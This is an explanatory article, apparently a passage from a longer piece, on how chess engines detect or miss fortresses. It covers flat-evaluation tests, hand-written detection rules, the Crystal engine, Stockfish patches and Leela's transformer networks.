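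Some of the gap rule's +50 Elo is doubtful, however, and +40 is the safer figure. Choosing by the highest earlier score, by visits or by the lower confidence bound gave only about +40. In these matches, the gap rule could only swap players whose earlier averages were within 0.004 of the best, on a scale from −1 to +1, and a difference that small is worth about 1.4 Elo. Leaving out one game can reorder nearly tied players, so the extra 10 Elo seems more likely to come from a quirk of the test than from better choices.

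In a second test, the researchers chose players using 90 seeds and tried those choices on 30 new ones. The team scored 59.8 percent, higher than the main result and even the hindsight score in the table, so the estimates evidently vary by a few points between sets of games. Still, the result confirms that the choices work in new games against the same AlphaZero.

The conditions also suited the team. Its players chose more varied opening moves at 400 simulations than at 100,000, so in a match with longer thinking time the team might have fewer different moves to choose from.

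The matches also gave little evidence of whether the players could recognise a drawn position such as a fortress, because so few games were drawn. By the paper's tally, player 0 won an average of 49.2 of the 74 openings as White, lost 22.2 and drew 2.6. As Black it drew 2.0. About 3 percent of all the games were drawn, compared with 72 percent in AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017.

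Monroe and colleagues improved Leela by more than 100 Elo by replacing its network with a newly designed one of about the same size. They played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The gain was at least twice the diverse team's and required no additional searches or knowledge of the opponent, although Elo differences from different opponents and time limits aren't strictly comparable.

### Later work on teams of chess networks

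DeepMind first posted its results in August 2023, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication by October 2026. One obstacle is that AlphaZero remains closed, so a full replication would mean training both the team and the baseline from scratch. In a smaller experiment, researchers could pool several of Leela's public networks and count how many of the 53 Penrose positions at least one of them gets right. This would show whether networks that share no weights also share these errors, though it wouldn't test the diversity reward.

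Some of the same researchers, including Zahavy, turned to making puzzles. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) presents an expert review of chess compositions from the system that Feng and colleagues built. It shares the earlier paper's interest in creativity but leaves open whether a retrained diverse team would solve more puzzles.

*Checkmating One, by Using Many* (2024) combines chess networks differently, using several expert networks, each for a different phase of the game, inside one tree search. Each network's phase is fixed in advance, so the engine doesn't need to compare ten finished searches and estimate which player is most reliable.

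In one experiment, the networks started learning from random weights, as AlphaZero's does. The best version ended more than 100 Elo ahead of an ordinary tree search, while a version that trained the experts separately was lagging by about 100 Elo after ten updates. The engine is still weaker than Stockfish and other leading programs, and Elo is easier to gain at its level than at the top.

Dividing positions by phase is also unlikely to separate fortresses from similar positions. A locked pawn wall and a similar wall with a gap would normally be in the same phase, so the same expert would have to tell them apart.

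## Can detection rules or better networks recognise fortresses?

A solid pawn wall and a wall with a gap can look nearly identical on the board, but an engine should respond to them differently as it searches deeper. A deep enough search starts to find a way through if one exists, and otherwise finds nothing new. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) turned this difference into a test for ordinary engines.

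### Evaluations that stop rising

The method compares an engine's evaluations of the same position at increasing depths. In a won position the evaluations tend to rise, because a deeper search reaches positions closer to mate. In a fortress the extra material keeps them high, but from some depth onward they hardly change. Several moves also tend to end up with about the same evaluation, since none of them makes progress.

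Guid and Bratko chose 12 positions that the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky classed as fortresses in his endgame manual. They analysed them with Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, two top engines of the time, at depths from 2 to 20 half-moves. Both engines' evaluations levelled off in all 12 positions, though Houdini's still fluctuated slightly. In one simple fortress, Rybka's five best moves had practically the same evaluation from depth 9 onward. In another, with a queen against a bishop, the stronger side's lead stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth.

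The method would also have flagged Penrose's 2017 position, where Corbit had read an engine's flat score in the same way.

### False alarms

A won position can produce flat evaluations too. In another of Dvoretsky's examples, White seems unable to get past Black's wall but can win by sacrificing two of its last three pawns, starting with g3 to g4. On its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend this move even at depth 30. The evaluations of the moves it ranked higher stayed flat, so the method would classify the position as a fortress.

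Guid and Bratko therefore add a second step. When the evaluations of the best moves stop improving, the user can make the engine calculate an exact evaluation for every legal move, which alpha-beta search normally avoids doing for rejected moves to save time. The user then looks for a move whose evaluation keeps rising, even if it starts low. The pawn sacrifice started low because it loses material, but its evaluation rose between depths 2 and 10, and it became Rybka's first choice at depth 17. Analysing every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds, but deeper searches of this kind are often too slow for a tournament game.

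An older version of Rybka produced flat evaluations for a different reason. With a king and rook against a lone king, which is an easy win, it gave every winning position a score of 4.92 from depth 4 upwards, so the scores didn't show which positions were closer to mate. Guid and Bratko had it play 100 games from positions where mate was 16 moves away. When it searched 10 half-moves ahead, it failed to win 19 of them within the fifty-move limit. When it searched 2 half-moves ahead, its evaluations rose as the game went on, and it won every game in a separate test from random positions.

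Guid and Bratko don't define how flat an evaluation has to be. Tsvetkov, in *Endgame fortress handling*, a TalkChess thread, proposed exact limits. An engine would declare a draw when three conditions hold:

- The pieces other than pawns are worth less than a quarter of their total at the start of the game.
- One side leads by more than three pawns.
- The lead has grown by no more than half a pawn in the last ten moves by each side.

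Tsvetkov restricted the rule to endgames because a search can easily miss a pawn break when more pieces are on the board. But the old Rybka's rook endings would have met all three conditions during the long stretches when it couldn't find the mate. He also doubted one of his examples because he had overlooked a way for the queen to get in.

Neither proposal included a test on won positions, so nobody knows how often these rules mistake wins for fortresses. Even a modest error rate would matter. For illustration, suppose 5 of 100 positions with a large material lead are fortresses. If a rule flags all 5 and also one in ten of the 95 wins, it flags about 15 positions, and about two thirds of those flags are wrong.

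### Rules that look at the board

H. G. Muller objected to Tsvetkov's rule because an engine shouldn't need to search 20 half-moves to recognise such simple positions. He wanted the evaluation to contain the necessary knowledge. This fortress from the thread shows what he had in mind:

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  p  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  r  .  .  p
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  Q  .  .  .  .
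3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  P  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Almost all of White's strength is in the queen, so White shouldn't give it up, even for two of Black's pieces. The queen can make progress only by taking something unprotected. But Black's king protects the f7 pawn, that pawn protects the rook, and the rook protects the h6 pawn. The rook also keeps White's king away. Black can move the rook between e6 and g6, and the f7 pawn protects it on both squares.

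Muller suggested a quick first check for warning signs, such as a side with nearly all its value in one piece, a trapped king, or more than six interlocked pawns. Only positions with such signs would need closer analysis. For Penrose's 2017 position, he proposed in zenpawn's thread that an engine could start with pieces that have no moves, since many engines already count each piece's moves. If only other immobile pieces block them, they are permanently trapped, and the engine can leave them out of the material count.

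These checks are fast, but someone has to write one for each kind of fortress. The interlocked pawns also only suggest a fortress, because a sacrifice like g3 to g4 may still break through.

### Crystal

Joseph Ellis built fortress detection into a complete engine, Crystal. He derived Crystal from Stockfish and first published it in August 2019, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal* page. Chess Engines Diary's *Chess egnine* (2022) lists three problems that Crystal tries to solve: engines skip important moves because they prune too much, they miss fifty-move-rule draws that lie beyond their search, and the main line they display can be unreliable.

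Ellis explained the fortress code in a discussion of a position from a game that Stockfish played against itself. White had a queen and four pawns against a rook, a bishop and three pawns, and Stockfish put White about four pawns ahead, as zamar (2010) reported in *Funny fortress position*. Ten years later, another forum member analysed the position with Black Diamond XI, an engine that includes Ellis's code. It put Black 3.17 pawns behind at depth 1, but its score was 0.00 at depth 15, after 0.20 seconds, and remained so at depth 26. No tablebase can confirm the draw because there are 12 pieces on the board.

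An ordinary search can stop in a line where the players are only shuffling pieces, and then it returns the high material evaluation. Crystal searches such lines further. On the main line it continues until the result is settled, but elsewhere it does this only at shallow depths to save time. It also directly changes its evaluation of these positions.

Louis Zulli pointed out in zamar's thread that to steer a game towards a fortress from the middlegame, an engine still has to recognise the fortress at the end of its search. If it evaluates the position as +5 instead of 0, it won't choose that line. Ellis replied that this was why he had changed the evaluation as well as the search.

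Uri Blass suggested letting Stockfish quickly play out a suspected fortress against itself and moving the evaluation towards a draw if the game was drawn. Another member objected that every such game could be drawn because the engine kept missing the one winning move. Self-play training has the same weakness when both copies of an engine miss a win.

Crystal can also mistake a won position for a fortress. On a later page of *Crystal Update* (2020), Mark Thellen posted a puzzle in which he thought White had to promote a pawn to a rook, because promoting to a queen would allow a fortress. Crystal also evaluated the queen promotion as a draw. Ellis played the line out and concluded that the queen wins too. White later has to sacrifice the promoted piece, and Ellis thought Crystal had pruned this sacrifice more heavily when the piece was a queen, because losing a queen looks worse than losing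 a rook. When Thellen started Crystal just before the promotion, it quickly found the winning plan, which Stockfish 11 didn't.

Ellis acknowledged that Crystal gives up a fair amount of search depth to search more carefully. But writing as jhellis3 (2020) in *Crystal Update*, he reported that new changes to the fortress code and the search hadn't noticeably weakened its play. Crystal solved only one more position than Stockfish 15 on the Penrose set.

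In another thread, *Crystal 8* (2024), Ellis wrote that Crystal had become much weaker after he merged in newer Stockfish code. He suspected he had made a mistake, but he also thought that settings tuned for Stockfish might no longer suit Crystal's search. He had released Crystal 9 by May 2025 but wasn't sure there would be another version.

### Is fortress code worth its cost?

In zenpawn's thread, Corbit agreed that a simple detector could solve Penrose's position in a fraction of a second, but he expected it to make an engine weaker overall. Another programmer, Evert, explained that this is because every extra check slows the search, and engines often defend fortresses correctly anyway, since most moves that break them lose quickly. Muller thought a well-designed check would slow the search too little to measure.

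The code has to help fairly often to make up for even a small slowdown. Between equal opponents, 1 Elo is worth about 0.14 percentage points of expected score. If the code slowed an engine enough to lower its rating by 1 Elo, it would have to gain the engine an extra half point in about one game in 350 to make up the loss.

Evert is right about many defensive positions. In *The computer unsolvable position*, a discussion of a Penrose position with an extra white knight, a forum member says engines find a drawing line within milliseconds and never suggest a losing move. But this helps only the defender, and the stronger side also has to know which trades to avoid.

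In one of Guid and Bratko's examples, which appears to come from the 1970 game between Petrosian and Hazai, Black offers a queen. If White takes it, Black can seal the wall and draw. White can instead bring the king to a4 and the knight to b3, win the a5 pawn and eventually win the game. Every leading engine of the time took the queen, a mistake that good play afterwards could not have reversed.

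Stockfish's programmers accept changes aimed at fortresses when they make the engine stronger. SFisGOD (2020) explained in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633* that one patch restored an older feature, which extends the search after late irreversible moves, to help the engine keep a fortress. The programmers had removed the feature when Stockfish still used only a hand-written evaluation, but it became useful again with the neural network. In the longer of two tests, the patched version won 1,013 games, lost 891 and drew 12,512, a gain of about 3 Elo.

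Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes another patch, from when Stockfish used both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. When one side was far ahead in material, Stockfish used the hand-written evaluation because it was faster, though it evaluated some fortresses poorly. If the pieces kept shuffling, the engine gradually switched to the network. The patch made it switch sooner, so that it would spend less time on fortress lines. In a test of 73,616 games, the patched version won 2,326 and lost 2,143, a gain of less than 1 Elo. The argument that rules out slow detectors therefore doesn't rule out adjustments like these, which take little computation.

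### How a transformer connects distant squares

A better network might recognise fortresses without special code. In 2017, Sergei Markoff suggested in zenpawn's thread training a network on positions that strong engines had scored highly but then drawn. Leela's developers instead changed the design of the network that evaluates every position.

AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Information about a bishop on a1 has to pass through several layers before the network can combine it with information about h8, although the bishop may be able to get there in one move. A transformer can connect the two squares in a single layer.

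Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, represent each of the 64 squares by a list of $d$ numbers. Let $x_i$ be the list for square $i$. For each pair of squares, the network calculates how relevant square $j$ is to square $i$:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$W^Q$ and $W^K$ are tables of numbers that the network learns in training. It then converts the scores for square $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

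$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

If there were only three squares, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses these weights to combine information from all the squares into a new list for square $i$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V$$

$W^V$ is another learned table. These formulas do not depend on how far apart the squares are or whether they share a diagonal, so Monroe and Chalmers add learned numbers for each pair of squares to let the network represent how pieces move.

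Each layer contains several attention heads, which perform this calculation in parallel with different learned numbers. In the largest network Monroe and Chalmers trained, most heads came to connect squares that are a bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move apart. One head connects squares of the same colour. That could in principle help with the Penrose positions, where the defender's pieces are safe because they stand on the colour the bishops can't reach. But the head's existence doesn't show that the network uses it that way.

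In the newer design that Monroe and colleagues describe in *Chessformer*, the connections also depend on the position. The network summarises the whole board and uses this summary to adjust each $e_{ij}$. Monroe and colleagues note that distant squares are less closely connected when the pawns are locked, which matters in many fortresses.

In a comparison of small networks, the new design predicted moves 1.9 percentage points more accurately than one that only labels each square with its place on the board, but game results only 0.3 points more accurately. Predicting results matters most for fortresses, though an average over ordinary games could hide a larger gain in rare locked positions.

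### Fortresses in Leela's games

A game between Leela and Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship provides direct evidence. Monroe and Chalmers report that Leela, using one of their transformers, built a fortress from a lost position and drew. At one point, only moving the king to g7 held the draw. Stockfish's evaluation was +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and it stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate +3 with a winning chance of more than 99 percent.

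They also gave their largest network this position and one from another game, in which Leela could trap a White rook by advancing a pawn to b4. They then removed the White pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible. The table gives the network's predictions for Leela's side, in percent.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Policy for the key move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortress, king to g7 | 2.2 | 76.3 | 21.5 | 92.8 |
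| Rook can be trapped, pawn to b4 | 40.3 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 37.0 |
| Same position without the b2 pawn | 17.1 | 77.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The network's prediction for the fortress works out to an expected score of about 40 percent, close enough to a draw to pass on the Penrose set, and its policy strongly favours the right move. The rook position gives better evidence of what the network responds to, because removing White's pawn increases Black's material advantage but lowers the network's estimate of Black's chances. The network had evidently learned that the trapped rook mattered more than the pawn. Monroe and Chalmers don't show a similarly altered version of the fortress.

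Leela built another fortress against Stockfish in April 2025. The Spectator reports that Stockfish evaluated its position as practically a certain win before Leela gave up its queen on move 47. White's queen and rooks then could not get into Leela's position. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves before sacrificing a rook to open the position, but Leela still covered every square where the queen could enter. Stockfish still won the match.

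These examples show that Leela can find and hold some fortresses that Stockfish misjudges. But people picked the examples because Leela did well, so they don't show how often it succeeds. They don't prove that the transformer design is responsible for these successes either, because Leela also searched during the games and its network learned from a large set of recent self-play games.

Some players say that Leela does no better than Stockfish on locked positions with useless extra material. A Lichess discussion, *Why is Stockfish unable to solve this relatively easy study?*, contains one example that contradicts this claim and one that supports it. One user reports that Leela seemed to solve a locked position in which another engine moved its king back and forth, even at depth 75. In a second position, Leela moved its king off the correct square. Other engines kept the king there but evaluated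 the position as winning for Black. The user doesn't say which Leela network they used.

Leela's transformers have also won tournaments. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 11th cup and won two of the championship's other events. Their main results measure playing strength, puzzle solving and the prediction of human moves, not fortress recognition. They also compare a convolutional Leela network with a transformer of almost equal size. Without search, the convolutional network's policy solved 82.1 percent of 10,000 puzzles and the transformer's solved 93.5 percent. Testing both networks on the Penrose set would show whether the transformer's advantage extends to fortresses.

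### Current engines and the Penrose position

The Stockfish team says that version 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. It attributes this partly to correction history, which adjusts the engine's evaluations using patterns found during the search. If a certain kind of position keeps turning out worse than first estimated, the engine can lower its estimate for similar positions. The release notes give no figures for fortresses.

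This approach may help less in Penrose's 2017 position, because the search can correct an evaluation only after finding a different result deeper in the tree. The draw in this position is usually too deep for the search to reach.

Published verdicts on that position come mostly from older engines. One of them, pedantFishW, scored it 0.00, a draw, when Peter Martan analysed it in 2017. His result in zenpawn's thread took 1 minute 50 seconds and a search of about four billion positions, but he had first stepped forward and backward through some moves. Engines can keep results from such analysis in memory, so this doesn't show that the program would have found the draw unaided.
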